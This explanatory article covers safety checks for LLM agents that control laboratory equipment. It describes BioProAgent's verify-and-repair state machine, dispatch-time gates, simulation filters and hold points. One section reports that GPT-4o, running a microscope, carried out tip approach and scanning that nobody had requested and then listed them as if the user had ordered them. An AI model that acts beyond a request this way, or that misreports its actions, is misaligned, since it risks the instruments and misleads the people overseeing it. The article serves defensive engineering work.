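# Design-verify-rectify loops for LLM agents that control irreversible laboratory equipment

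## What is a design-verify-rectify loop, and which laboratory actions cannot be undone?

In a design-verify-rectify loop, a language model drafts a protocol or control code for laboratory equipment, and a separate check accepts or rejects the draft. A rejection goes back to the model as an error to repair, and only drafts that pass reach the hardware. This suits laboratories because a model can rewrite a plan any number of times before a run, but much of what happens during the run cannot be undone.

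Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who named the loop in *BioProAgent*, describe a case in which a language model wrote a command to spin a centrifuge at 25,000 g, or 25,000 times the force of gravity. The rotor's limit was 15,000 g, so the command would have subjected it to two-thirds more than its maximum load. The syntax was valid and the function existed, so a check of the code alone would not have caught the error. Their system, also called BioProAgent, compared the number with a stored list of device limits, blocked the command and had the model rewrite it. The second version set the centrifuge to 15,000 g.

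Liu and colleagues ran their tests in simulation, so no real rotor was at risk. Many commercial centrifuges also have an overspeed interlock, which blocks a run while the speed setting exceeds the rotor's rating. A pipette has no comparable device to prevent it from dispensing the wrong reagent, so something else has to check the reagent first.

### Acting first and looking afterwards

An LLM agent is a language model in a control loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. The model itself only produces text, so it acts by emitting a tool call, a structured request such as the centrifuge command, which a separate program executes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts a research system as an agent if it selects the next action within some stage of the work,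 but not if a person directs every step.

Machines chose laboratory experiments long before language models existed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues in 1990. King defines a self-driving laboratory as one that chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments by itself within a set domain, using each round of results to determine the next. He traces the design to Eve, a robot for early-stage drug discovery.

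Most such laboratories have been narrow. Liu and colleagues describe even the well-known robotic chemists and materials laboratories as tied to rigid, task-specific workflows. That rigidity also gave some protection, because engineers had decided in advance which operations could occur. An agent that writes its own code can call any operation the programming interface offers, in any order and with any numerical values.

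The plainest control loop for an agent of this kind is ReAct, which Yao and colleagues published in 2022. It alternates reasoning with action:

1. The model writes a short piece of reasoning and issues a tool call.
2. Software runs the call and adds the result, the "observation", to the text the model reads.
3. The model reasons again with the observation in view, and the cycle repeats until the model declares the task finished.

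If a call fails, the error message is an observation, and the model can try something else. This is sensible for a web search, where the model can just run another query, but in a laboratory the observation that reveals a mistake arrives after the mistake has had its effect.

ReAct feeds results back to the agent, so it is a little unfair of Liu and colleagues to call standard agents such as ReAct "open-loop". However, ReAct does not require a stop between the tool call and its execution, so an agent can have a checking tool available and never call it.

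In some laboratory work, it is fine to act first and check afterward. In *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents calibrate a superconducting quantum processor. One agent broke a procedure into stages and ran the code for each stage. Inspection agents then read the resulting plots and wrote a report, which determined the next stage. The system worked for hours on its own and produced entangled quantum states at a level Cao and colleagues consider equal to a human expert's. Each inspection came after the experiment, which was probably acceptable because a calibration measurement that goes badly usually only needs to be repeated.

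### Four kinds of irreversible effect

An irreversible action is a physical action whose effect nobody can undo at acceptable cost. The effects fall into four kinds.

- Material runs out. A robot that adds the wrong buffer to a sample has spent both. Liu and colleagues point out that a mix-up between two similar reagent identifiers is enough to make an experiment fail.
- Equipment breaks or wears. The overloaded rotor is the sudden version. There is a slow version too: too much scanning can degrade the tip of a probe microscope, as Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) note in the preprint *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*. No single scan does the damage, so a check that looks at one command at a time has nothing to object to.
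- A physical state disappears. An ion trap of the common radio-frequency type holds charged atoms in place with an oscillating electric field. Switch the drive off and the ions escape. The apparatus is intact, but the thing under study has gone.
- People or surroundings come to harm. An agent that heats a flask of solvent with the cooling water off could fill a room with flammable vapour. King counts the direct link from machine reasoning to dangerous physical actions among the risks of the whole field.

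One command can do several of these at once. A rotor that fails at speed destroys the samples inside it, wrecks the centrifuge and may endanger anyone standing nearby. For the ion trap, the usual emergency setting, "off", is the command that causes the loss. A bad command can also break parts of an ion trap, and *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026), from the Duke Quantum Center, gives damage to the apparatus as a reason for authorising an agent's commands before they run.

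### Why physics alone does not decide

Whether a laboratory action counts as irreversible depends on how much time and resources it takes to remedy. Many real mistakes can be remedied, and some deviations are too small to matter in most cases. For example, a pipette that delivers 101 microlitres instead of 100 rarely ruins anything. Liu and colleagues write that any deviation in parameters can lead to equipment failure, lost samples or irreproducible results, which is too strong as a general rule.

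A laboratory can replace lost ions, and where loading is automatic the interruption may be short. But the quantum state the old ions carried cannot be recovered, so losing them matters little between experiments but ruins a run in progress. Superconducting processors like the one Cao and colleagues used work at millikelvin temperatures. Letting such a chip warm up need not harm it, but cooling it again typically takes a day or more, and then it has to be recalibrated. A worn microscope tip can be fixed by replacing the probe, while a damaged scanner can put the instrument out of use for far longer.

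The consequences of an error also depend on whether someone is there to correct it. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a model told the equipment to seal a plate of samples and then transfer liquid into it. A technician could peel off the film and carry on, but in an unattended laboratory the same commands may end the run or drive a pipette tip into the film.

Whether an error can be corrected also depends on how soon someone notices it. A person can often correct a wrong setting on a heating block if they notice it within seconds, but not after the protein has denatured.

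A command's name is therefore not enough to classify it as safe or dangerous. A `transfer` command is harmless if the tube contains water but irreversible if it contains the last of a patient's biopsy. A checker that reads the command without information about the tube's contents will treat both cases the same.

### Where the loop came from

Coscientist, which Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023, is the usual starting point for discussing language models that control laboratory hardware. King describes it as a combination of language models with internet search, documentation search, code execution and experimental automation. It carried out the Suzuki-Miyaura and Sonogashira couplings, two well-known reactions for joining carbon fragments. *A Review of Large Language Models and Autonomous Agents in Chemistry* (2024) describes this work as semi-automatic, with people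 handling the initial reagents and solvents. A person was therefore still close to the physical process, though not necessarily as a safeguard.

ChemCrow, another chemistry agent from 2023, provided an early reason not to let a model evaluate its own work. Ding and colleagues recount that its developers reported GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when used as an evaluator. The same year, researchers working on chemistry robots began returning a program checker's error messages to the model as prompts, a technique called verifier-assisted prompting. The parts of the loop therefore existed before BioProAgent named the cycle in March 2026 and put a fixed controller in charge of it.

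### What happened when agents ran a real microscope

The simplest safeguard is to tell the model in its standing prompt that the instrument is delicate and that certain steps need an explicit request, instead of using a checker. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the preprint on microscopy agents, provides evidence on how well this works with real hardware.

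An atomic force microscope maps a surface by drawing a sharp tip across it. The tip sits on a flexible strip, the cantilever, whose bending reveals the height of the surface. Bringing the tip down to the sample is delicate because a bad approach can ruin the tip, the sample or both.

Mandal and colleagues built a system called AILA around such an instrument. A planning model receives the user's request and passes it to one of two agents. One operates the microscope by finding example code in a store of documentation, adapting it and running it. The other analyses the images. The test set, AFMBench, has 100 tasks, 56 basic and 44 advanced. A basic task might be to set the image width or withdraw the tip, and an advanced one might be to take an image with given settings and then find the greatest height in it. Of the 100 tasks, 66 involve the agent that operates the microscope.

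Four models attempted every task three times, for 300 trials per model. Researchers judged the results by inspecting the microscope's software and the logs.

| Model | Trials with an error | Most frequent error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | faulty code (21.7%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.6% | wrong agent chosen (28.3%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.6% | faulty code (32.0%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.6% | faulty code (32.0%) |

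GPT-4o's overall success rate was 65 per cent and GPT-3.5's was 32.8 per cent. Although Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten the other models on earlier question-and-answer tests in materials science, it made errors in half its trials here, mostly by handing work to the wrong agent. Mandal and colleagues computed success and error rates on different bases, so the two do not add up to 100 per cent.

GPT-4o departed from its instructions in 5.7 per cent of its trials, about 17 of the 300. These departures are less common than faulty code but more worrying, because much faulty code crashes and returns an error message. The preprint gives the rate of departures as 15 per cent, which cannot be right, because the separate error types would then add up to more than the total.

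In one of these cases, which has a published log, the user asked only for a change of cantilever type in the software. GPT-4o made the change, and the tool reported success. The model then looked up and ran the code for approaching the sample, and did the same for scanning. Its closing message listed all three actions as though the user had ordered them. Mandal and colleagues call the tip movements potentially risky. A user who changes the cantilever setting may, for instance, be about to swap the probe by hand. The researchers named the behaviour "sleepwalking" and saw it in other models too.

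The preprint's supplement also includes AILA's standing prompts. One tells the agent to handle the code with care because it controls the microscope. Another lists the steps for capturing an image and has the tip approach only "if directed to do so". Mandal and colleagues do not state that this exact wording was in use during the logged run, so the log does not conclusively show that the model overrode an explicit rule. It does show that the model went well beyond a short, unambiguous request. The team also found that small changes in a prompt's wording could determine whether GPT-4o finished a task, which is a weakness if prompts are meant to serve as a safety barrier.

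AILA did have a repair loop. When a script failed, the error went back to the agent, which could try again for up to 20 rounds. But the scripts ran on the instrument itself, and only a failure triggered a repair. The unrequested approach ran without an error, so it didn't trigger one.

As a further safeguard, Mandal and colleagues sorted the microscope's functions into general and critical groups and withheld the documentation for the critical group from the agents. Critical functions, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, are those where even a minor coding error could seriously damage the instrument. Tip control is in the general group because hardly any experiment can do without it, so the sleepwalking agent used a function it was allowed to use, but did so when nobody had asked it to.

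All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often a current model would do the same. Whatever the rate, AILA's design had no point at which a valid but unrequested command had to wait for approval. A table of limits like the one that caught the centrifuge command would not have stopped an unrequested approach with ordinary settings, because such an approach breaks no limit. The checker would have needed to compare the command with the request. Mandal and colleagues considered having a person review risky actions but decided against it because they thought waiting for human answers would delay an otherwise autonomous system.

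## How does the loop run, step by step?

BioProAgent uses a finite state machine to run the kind of stopping point that the microscope agent AILA lacked. This controller has a fixed set of states and fixed rules for moving between them, and it determines what the language model should do next. The model writes the protocol and the code, while ordinary software moves the work from one stage to the next.

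Liu and colleagues use states to represent stages of writing and checking, whereas a state in a conventional robot might represent a movement, such as carrying a plate from A to B. They argue that the same controller can therefore serve molecular cloning and chemical synthesis without a redesign. This choice also means that no state records what the equipment is doing.

The model writes two kinds of document. A draft is a protocol in ordinary language. A program is machine code for the devices, written in JSON, a structured text format that other software can read. Each pass through the algorithm goes as follows:

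1. The controller reads five signals, which record what exists so far and what the checks found, and uses them to select a state.
2. If the state is one of the two repair states, the controller adds the failed verdict to the model's prompt.
3. The model produces one action, such as a draft or a program.
4. The system checks the result. A second prompt to a language model reviews drafts, and a rule engine checks programs.
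5. A program that passes joins the finished protocol. A program that fails triggers the interlock, which forces the next pass into code repair.
6. The controller records the state, the action and the signals, and starts another pass.

The passes end when the controller reaches a state called SUCCESS or uses up a fixed number of steps.

### The objective

Liu and colleagues define the best protocol, P\*, with a formula that multiplies three terms. In slightly simplified notation:

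`P* = the P that maximises Pr(P | I, E) × Ks(P) × Kp(P)`

I is the user's request, and E is the available hardware, reagents and physical conditions. Pr(P | I, E) is the probability that the language model writes protocol P given both. Ks equals 1 if P passes the scientific check and 0 if it fails. Kp is defined the same way for the physical check.

Because each protocol's probability is multiplied by its check results, a high probability cannot make up for a failed check. Suppose the model could write three protocols, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first exceeds a device limit and the second lacks a control sample, so both score zero. The third passes both checks and has the highest score, 0.2. If all three failed, they would all score zero and none would be worth running.

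Nobody could score every possible protocol to carry out this maximisation, so the algorithm has the model write one draft and repair it until it passes. The result may be acceptable without being the most probable acceptable protocol.

The formula also applies both checks to the same P, but the system applies the scientific check to the draft and the physical check to the program. The scientific reviewer receives the user's request along with the draft, so it may notice an unrequested step, such as AILA's approach to the sample. But it doesn't see a step that first appears when the model turns the draft into code.

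### Short references in place of device schemas

Before the model can write a program, it needs a list of the available devices and the commands they accept. According to Liu and colleagues, a raw device schema, the formal description of a device's commands and parameters, is often longer than 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In one metabolomics task, a ReAct agent stopped at its seventh step after retrieved schemas had filled its context, the text a model can process at once.

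BioProAgent keeps the bulky data in a store outside the prompt. The procedure, which Liu and colleagues call semantic symbol grounding, has three steps:

1. The system gives each stored item a short key and shows the model only the key and a brief preview of the content.
2. The model writes its action with the key in it, much as a programmer writes a variable's name instead of its value.
3. Before a tool runs, the system replaces the key with the full stored data.

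The size of the prompt then depends on the number of keys and the length of their previews, and hardly at all on the length of the schemas. Liu and colleagues report that this cuts token use by a factor of about six. The prompt also includes the current state, earlier states and actions, and any background knowledge the system has retrieved from long-term memory.

Liu and colleagues also use Φ for matching everyday names to registered items. In one run, the system matched "Kit_A" to the identifier 10038. Matching a phrase in the draft to a particular kit requires judgement, so it can go wrong in different ways from swapping a key for its stored data, which is a mechanical lookup that loses nothing. BioProAgent leaves this judgement to a language model instructed to use registered identifiers.

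A registry lookup can catch some bad matches. When a program drew liquid from `new_plate`, which was not in the registry, the rule engine rejected it and the model substituted `plate_1`. But a reference to the wrong plate still passes the lookup if that plate exists.

The matching prompt also requires the model to label every step. "AUTO" marks a step the platform can run, "EXTERNAL" a step for a device outside the platform, and "MANUAL" a step for a person. BioProAgent's output can therefore mix machine commands with instructions for staff.

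### Five signals and eight rules

The controller does not read the draft or the code. It sees five numbers:

| Signal | Possible values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0, 1 | whether background material is available |
| Draft | 0, 1 | whether a draft exists |
| Code | 0, 1 | whether a program exists |
| Scientific verdict | −1, 0, 1 | failed, pending, passed |
| Physical verdict | −1, 0, 1 | failed, pending, passed |

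In this order, (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) means the system has background material and a draft that has not yet been reviewed. There are 2³ × 3² = 72 possible combinations.

The priority matrix is a list of rules that selects the next state based on the signals. If several conditions hold at once, the rule with the lowest number applies.

| Priority | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a program exists and failed the physical check | RECTIFY_CODE |
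| 2 | a draft exists and failed the scientific check | RECTIFY_DRAFT |
| 3 | knowledge is available and no draft exists | DESIGN_DRAFT |
| 4 | a draft exists and passed the scientific check | DESIGN_CODE |
| 5 | a draft exists and its scientific check is pending | VERIFY_DRAFT |
| 6 | a program exists and passed the physical check | SUCCESS |
| 7 | the request is ambiguous | CLARIFY_INTENT |
| 8 | no other rule applies | stay in the current state |

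The controller applies the two repair rules first so that a failed check takes priority over any other work. Because the controller responds only to the signals, the model cannot make it move on while a program is still rejected.

The ranking also means that no rule leads from a rejected program back to the draft. If the draft called for 25,000 g, the controller would send the model to repair the code each time the program was rejected, and the approved draft would still specify the impossible speed.

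Rule 7 depends on a sixth signal, for ambiguity, which the formal definition of the signals leaves out. It also ranks below rule 3, under which the model writes a draft once background material is available, even if the request is unclear. The system therefore asks the user for clarification only while it has neither background material nor a draft. Liu and colleagues also describe a FAILURE signal for risks that the registry does not cover, but no row of the matrix leads to it.

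### How one violation rejects a whole program

The scientific check is a language model whose prompt Liu and colleagues refined with experts. It looks for missing controls, faulty logic and biosafety problems. The scientific verdict becomes 1 if the model answers "PASS" and −1 otherwise.

The physical check is conventional software that compares the program with the hardware registry, a machine-readable list of 22 instruments with their permitted parameters and limits. The centrifuge's entry allows a speed of 500 to 15,000 g, a temperature of 4 to 40 °C and three brake settings. Pipetting steps may move 0.5 to 1,000 microlitres and must use a tip that suits the volume. Some constraints relate two values. For example, the lid of a PCR machine, which heats and cools samples to copy DNA, must be hotter than the reaction below it so that vapour does not condense on the lid.

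Liu and colleagues write the verdict as a double product:

`Kp(program) = ∏ over operations op, ∏ over constraints c on op's device, of Check(op, c)`

Check(op, c) equals 1 if operation op satisfies constraint c and 0 if it doesn't. For a centrifuge command with a forbidden speed but an acceptable duration, temperature and brake setting, the product is 0 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0. Multiplying that 0 by the results for the other operations also gives 0, so the whole program fails.

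If a program passed 999 of 1,000 checks, the average of its check scores would be 0.999, but their product would be 0. The product is the better choice where a single bad command can wreck a rotor.

When the rule engine returns a zero, it also returns an error message that shows which constraint failed. For the centrifuge, the message gave the requested speed and the rotor's maximum. The repair tool receives the program and this message.

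Check(op, c), as written, checks one operation at a time, which makes it simpler than the engine it describes. In one of the published corrections, the engine rejected a command to add reagent to a sealed plate. That command contains no information about a seal, so the formula could not have found the error, and the engine must have kept track of an earlier command that sealed the plate. The registry's rule that a source must hold more liquid than the pipette draws also requires a record of earlier commands, because earlier transfers change how much is left.

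It is also unclear whether a warning alone blocks a program. The engine grades problems as HALT or WARN. In the formula, any violation brings the product to zero, but the appendix links the interlock specifically to HALT. A program with only a warning would therefore fail under the formula but might pass under the appendix's description.

### The centrifuge command, from draft to acceptance

The centrifuge case comes from a set of 30 programs in which Liu and colleagues had planted errors, so the speed of 25,000 g may have been one of them, although they discuss it as the kind of value that a model hallucinates. The prompt for matching drafts to devices lists the centrifuge's range, so in an ordinary run the model would have had the limit in its prompt before writing the code. The rule engine is meant to catch code that exceeds the limit anyway.

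Liu and colleagues published the faulty command, the error message and the repair, but not the signal values. The values below come from applying their rules to a complete run with this error. Each row shows the signals after the event, in the order knowledge, draft, code, scientific verdict, physical verdict.

| Event | Signals | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The system has background material | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | rule 3: DESIGN_DRAFT |
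| The model writes a draft with a centrifuge step | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | rule 5: VERIFY_DRAFT |
| The reviewer approves the draft | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) | rule 4: DESIGN_CODE |
| The model writes code for 15 minutes at 25,000 g | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | the physical check runs at once |
| The rule engine finds that 25,000 exceeds 15,000 | (1, 1, 1, 1, −1) | rule 1: RECTIFY_CODE |
| The model changes the speed to 15,000 g | (1, 1, 1, 1, −1) | the physical check runs again |
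| The rule engine accepts the program | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | intended: rule 6, SUCCESS |

The rejection shows why the order of the rules matters. With signals of (1, 1, 1, 1, −1), rules 1 and 4 both apply. Under rule 4, the model would write new code without addressing the error. Rule 1 takes priority, so the model uses the error message to repair the existing code.

During the repair, the physical verdict stays at −1 until the new check finishes, even if the model's output states that the problem is fixed. If the new speed were 16,000 g, the verdict would remain −1 and the controller would select RECTIFY_CODE again.

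The repaired command keeps the 15-minute duration and stays within the rotor's limit, but no rule covers whether the slower spin still separates the sample.

### Why the printed rules never reach SUCCESS

The last row of the trace gives the intended result, but a controller following the matrix as printed would return to DESIGN_CODE and have the model write the program again. With signals of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), rule 6 applies because the program has passed. Rule 4 also applies because the approved draft still exists, and it outranks rule 6.

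Repeating the loop does not help. A draft's scientific verdict is always failed, passed or pending, and rules 2, 4 and 5 cover these three cases, so one of them takes priority over rule 6 whenever a draft exists. If there is knowledge but no draft, rule 3 takes priority over rule 6. Only 3 of the 72 combinations lead to SUCCESS, and in all of them a program has passed the physical check although the system has neither a draft nor any knowledge. An ordinary run would continue until it hit the step limit.

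Liu and colleagues give a separate formula for execution, under which a program runs if its physical verdict is 1 and otherwise nothing happens. The formula does not require the controller to be in SUCCESS. If the formula and the matrix are both taken literally, the controller would run the accepted program, have the model write another, and run that too. On real equipment, each run would use up samples.

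The actual software probably does not behave this way. Liu and colleagues published a log of the metabolomics task in which BioProAgent reached SUCCESS at step 8, with rule 6's condition listed as the trigger. The software must therefore differ from the printed matrix or handle the signals in a way the paper does not describe. For example, it could clear both the knowledge and draft signals once a program exists. Clearing only the draft signal would fail because rule 3 would then start a new draft.

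The matrix is easy to correct, either by moving rule 4 below rule 6 or by limiting rule 4 to cases in which no program exists yet. Either change leaves the two repair rules at the top, so the mistake does not undermine the idea of the interlock. But another laboratory could not build a working controller by copying the table as it stands.

Liu, Lv and colleagues released version 1.0 of the code on GitHub in December 2025, according to their project website, *BioPro Project*. That code should show how the software ends a run, which the preprint doesn't make clear. The version they published in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026 may also differ from the preprint.

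### Which tools the model may use

Selecting a state only helps if the model then does what the state calls for. BioProAgent has ten tools, and the planner's prompt assigns them to states:

| State | Tools |
|---|---|
| CLARIFY_INTENT | ask about the scope of the experiment |
| DESIGN_DRAFT | retrieve knowledge, write a draft |
| VERIFY_DRAFT | review the draft |
| RECTIFY_DRAFT | modify the draft, review it |
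| DESIGN_CODE | match the draft to devices, write the program |
| RECTIFY_CODE | repair the program, validate it |
| SUCCESS | ask the user for confirmation |

Liu and colleagues say the state machine prunes the available actions, and cite this prompt as the means of enforcement. The assignments appear in the prompt as "hard constraints", with an instruction that the model not use tools outside them, but also as "suggested actions".

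An instruction in a prompt makes a forbidden tool call less likely, while a hard filter blocks it by checking each call against the list allowed in the current state and refusing any call not on that list. AILA's unrequested tip movements are a reason to prefer the filter. BioProAgent may well have such a filter in its code, but the paper does not describe one.

The difference matters less for the physical check, because the algorithm runs the rule engine on any program the model produces in any state, including code written too early. The check also has to be automatic because the validation tool appears only under RECTIFY_CODE, which the controller enters only after a program has failed validation. If the system relied on the model to call the tool, a model that followed its instructions could never validate its first program.

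The scientific check has weaker protection. Suppose the model writes a draft and then, in VERIFY_DRAFT, ignores the prompt and produces a program without waiting for the review. If the program respects every device limit, the signals become (1, 1, 1, 0, 1). Rule 5 would correctly keep the controller in VERIFY_DRAFT. But the execution formula depends only on the physical verdict, which is 1, so it would allow the program to run without scientific review, even though the objective requires both checks. Either a hard filter on tools or adding the scientific verdict to the execution formula would prevent this.

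The paper is also unclear about when a user can object. The algorithm stores an accepted program, the execution formula runs it, and the prompt has the model ask the user for confirmation in SUCCESS. The project website describes requests for confirmation at critical decision points. A user can stop an irreversible step only if confirmation comes before execution, but neither the matrix nor the execution formula makes the hardware wait for an answer.

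## When do the checks fire, before and during a run?

BioProAgent finishes both its checks before any instrument moves, when mistakes exist only in the text. These checks therefore can't use observations of the plates. Later checks can use sensor readings, but by then the run may have consumed some of the material.

A short protocol shows why the timing matters. Suppose a laboratory has one tube of extract from a patient's biopsy, enough for a single attempt, and an LLM agent proposes to treat it with an enzyme:

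1. Place plate P7 on the deck of the liquid handler.
2. Pipette 50 microlitres of enzyme mix into well A1.
3. Add 40 microlitres of extract to the same well.
4. Warm the heating block to 37 °C.
5. Seal the plate and keep it on the block for 30 minutes.
6. Heat the block to 95 °C for five minutes to stop the enzyme.

Step 3 is irreversible. Before it, the laboratory can replace anything that goes wrong. After it, every mistake affects the only sample. A check can fire at six points:

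| Where the check fires | Information available | Cost of a rejection | What the agent can still repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the written plan | the intended steps and their order | another call to the model | everything |
| On the generated code | exact devices, commands and values | another call to the model | everything, if the loop allows a return to the plan |
| After a simulated run | the predicted effect of each command | simulation time and another call | everything, on the same condition |
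| At the dispatch of each command | current readings and the results of earlier steps | a pause with material on the deck | the waiting command and all later ones |
| During execution | live readings from a half-finished step | an interrupted step | only what comes next |
| After a step, before the next | the measured result | a delay or the end of the run | later steps, and the finished one if it is reversible |

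### Checks before anything moves

A reviewer of the written plan could notice that it mixes the extract with the enzyme before the heating block is warm, so the reaction would start at room temperature. A check of the code against device limits would miss this error, because warming the block late breaks no limit. That check would catch a temperature mistakenly set to 950 °C, an error the model may not make until it writes the code.

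A simulated run makes it possible to check values that a program calculates as it runs. If the code divides a volume by the number of wells, for example, the result doesn't appear in the code itself. The trapped-ion system at Duke therefore runs the agent's script in a simulator, which records every hardware operation in order. A filter then compares each operation with the limits for that device.

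The simulator has to assume what the instruments will measure. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, the simulated photon counter always returns zero. If a script does one thing after a count of zero and another after a count of five, the simulator runs only the first branch. Simulating every branch soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no measurements give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible paths, and a loop that repeats until a measurement comes out right has no fixed number of paths. The Duke team therefore rejects scripts it recognises as branching on measurements. Its calibration scripts fix all their hardware operations before reading any measurement, so the restriction hardly affected them. A protocol that adds more enzyme whenever a colour fails to change would need a later check, once the colour is known.

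Pre-run checks are easy to repeat. In *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents that write programs for physical equipment, Li, Luo and colleagues point out that software tests can run after every edit, whereas each physical test takes robot time. A simulator can stand in for the equipment, but they note that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also passes on the real equipment.

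*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) distinguishes clean failures from silent ones. In a clean failure, the system refuses an action or the action has no effect, and the agent finds out and can try again. In a silent failure, the action takes effect in the wrong place without an error, so a repair loop triggered by errors never starts. AILA's unrequested approach to the sample fits this description, although Althoubi's checkers would have missed it because they do not check whether an action matches what the user wanted.

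### Forced gates and optional checks

A developer can provide a checking tool and let the model choose when to call it, or have ordinary software run the check on every proposal. The optional version saves time on trivial steps, but it depends on the model flagging a possible error, which is hard for a model that has just written a wrong speed. Liu and colleagues gave ReAct the same rule engine that BioProAgent runs automatically, and found that ReAct often failed to call it.

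The two kinds of check can work together. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up and supervises series of optimisation experiments. One of its platforms is a robot for flow chemistry, in which reagents react while moving through tubing. The agent first compares its proposed conditions with the limits the platform reports. RoBridge, a separate program on the robot's computer, then validates the conditions again, rejects requests that do not fit the robot's recorded state, and admits only one campaign at a time. The agent's comparison helps it propose conditions that will pass, and RoBridge still provides protection if the agent skips that comparison.

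Simple checks are usually fast enough to be mandatory. Althoubi's checker for computer commands took a median of 2.55 milliseconds per command. Detailed simulations take much longer. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, recommends simplified models for routine operations and detailed ones for high-risk operations. A fixed rule should determine which is used, because letting the LLM choose would make the detailed check optional.

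A forced gate also needs a rule for when the check returns no verdict. If the simulator is unreachable, the Duke system blocks the command by default and holds it for a person.

### Checks at dispatch

The same command can be safe at one moment and wrong at another. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LabEvolver*, built a system that checks each action just before a real robot arm carries it out. The arm prepares solutions using a balance and a water-quality meter. The gate combines three tests:

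`Γ(s, a) = Γ_interface(s, a) ∧ Γ_procedure(s, a) ∧ Γ_physical(s, a)`

Here, s is the current state of the laboratory, a is the proposed action, and ∧ means "and". The first test checks whether the command is well formed, the second whether it fits the progress of the experiment, and the third whether the action is physically feasible now. For example, the gate blocks a command to pick up the pH meter while the arm is still holding a test tube. If the gate rejects an action, the agent receives a structured log and plans again. New readings update s after each accepted action.

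Wang and colleagues report that lessons from earlier trials reduced the number of blocked actions in a pH task by 60 per cent and the completion time by 48.2 per cent. The agent was evidently proposing fewer actions that the gate would reject, but the number of blocked actions doesn't measure how many unsafe ones passed.

*LabGuard* (2026) turns written safety rules into monitors that use the same timing. One monitor blocks a transfer that would release chlorine gas by mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. To detect such a transfer, the monitor needs an up-to-date record of what is already in the vessel.

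Blocking by default works for every command up to the irreversible step, but after that step a refusal can do harm. If the gate blocks the final heating step in the enzyme protocol because a temperature reading is missing, the enzyme keeps digesting the extract. Althoubi treats an unnecessary refusal as recoverable, which is reasonable for a file edit but not for a reaction in progress. The gate's designer therefore has to specify what happens to the material while a command is blocked.

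### Time of check and time of use

Suppose a camera shows at 9:00 that well A1 is empty, and the program passes its checks. At 9:20 a colleague uses the well for something else. The verdict was correct at 9:00, but the well is full by 9:30, when the robot runs the unchanged command and adds the enzyme mix.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied it in language-model agents using 66 software tasks, where the object that changed between check and use might be a file or a response from a web service. They tried rewriting prompts, monitoring the state for changes, and merging the check and the use into a single tool. They report a 95 per cent reduction in the time during which an attacker could exploit the gap. But the three methods together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw only from 12 to 8 per cent,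 according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field.

A laboratory's state can change without an attack, because liquid evaporates, colleagues borrow plates, and earlier steps deliver less than they should. The obvious remedy is to repeat the check at dispatch. The acceptable delay between check and action depends on how fast the state can change. A photograph of an empty well may remain valid for minutes if nobody is working at the bench, while a temperature reading from a vigorous reaction may be out of date within seconds.

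Another remedy, described in *Safe-SDL*, is for the system to lock the equipment and materials it needs before simulating an action, so that no other program can change them. A person can still lift the plate off the deck.

How a command identifies its target also affects whether it acts on the wrong one. Althoubi tested 640 edits to computer files, some of which had changed since the agent read them. When edits gave line numbers and the file had shifted by one line, 99.1 per cent silently went to the wrong place. When edits quoted the exact text to replace, none did, because an edit with no match failed cleanly. In a laboratory, a deck position works like a line number, so a command for "the plate in slot 2" acts on whatever plate is there. If the command gives the plate's barcode instead, the robot can refuse when someone has swapped the plate, though the barcode doesn't show whether a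 well is empty.

Limits can change between check and use as well. The Duke filter stores its approval of a script and lets an identical script skip the simulation next time. The approval does not expire, so if an operator later tightens a limit, the script can still run under the old one. The Duke team considered re-simulating every stored script after each change too much work, and relies on the operator to cancel the affected approvals. Storing the version number of the limits with each approval may take less work, because the filter could then re-simulate an outdated script only when the agent next submits it.

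### Placing a hold point before the irreversible step

A hold point is a place in a protocol where the equipment waits until stated conditions are met or a person approves the next step. It belongs directly before the irreversible step, after the reversible steps that could reveal a fault. The enzyme protocol then becomes:

1. Heat the empty block to 95 °C, then let it settle at 37 °C.
2. Place plate P7 on the deck, scan its barcode and confirm with a camera that well A1 is empty.
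3. Pipette 50 microlitres of enzyme mix into A1.
4. Hold. Continue only if the block still reads 37 °C, the barcode on the extract tube matches the request and the plate sealer is ready.
5. Add 40 microlitres of extract.
6. Seal the plate and keep it on the block for 30 minutes.
7. Heat the block to 95 °C for five minutes.

In the new order, a broken heater stops the run while the extract is still in its tube, whereas the original order reveals the fault only after the extract has mixed with the enzyme. The laboratory now loses at most some enzyme and a plate. The first step also tests the block at 95 °C, because the protocol needs that temperature later, when it is too late to find another block.

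The order of some steps is fixed. For instance, the robot has to add the extract before sealing the plate, so before adding it, the robot can check that the sealer is ready but not that the seal will hold. Preparations can also expire. Enzyme mix may lose activity at room temperature, so the hold needs a time limit, after which the robot discards the mix and prepares more.

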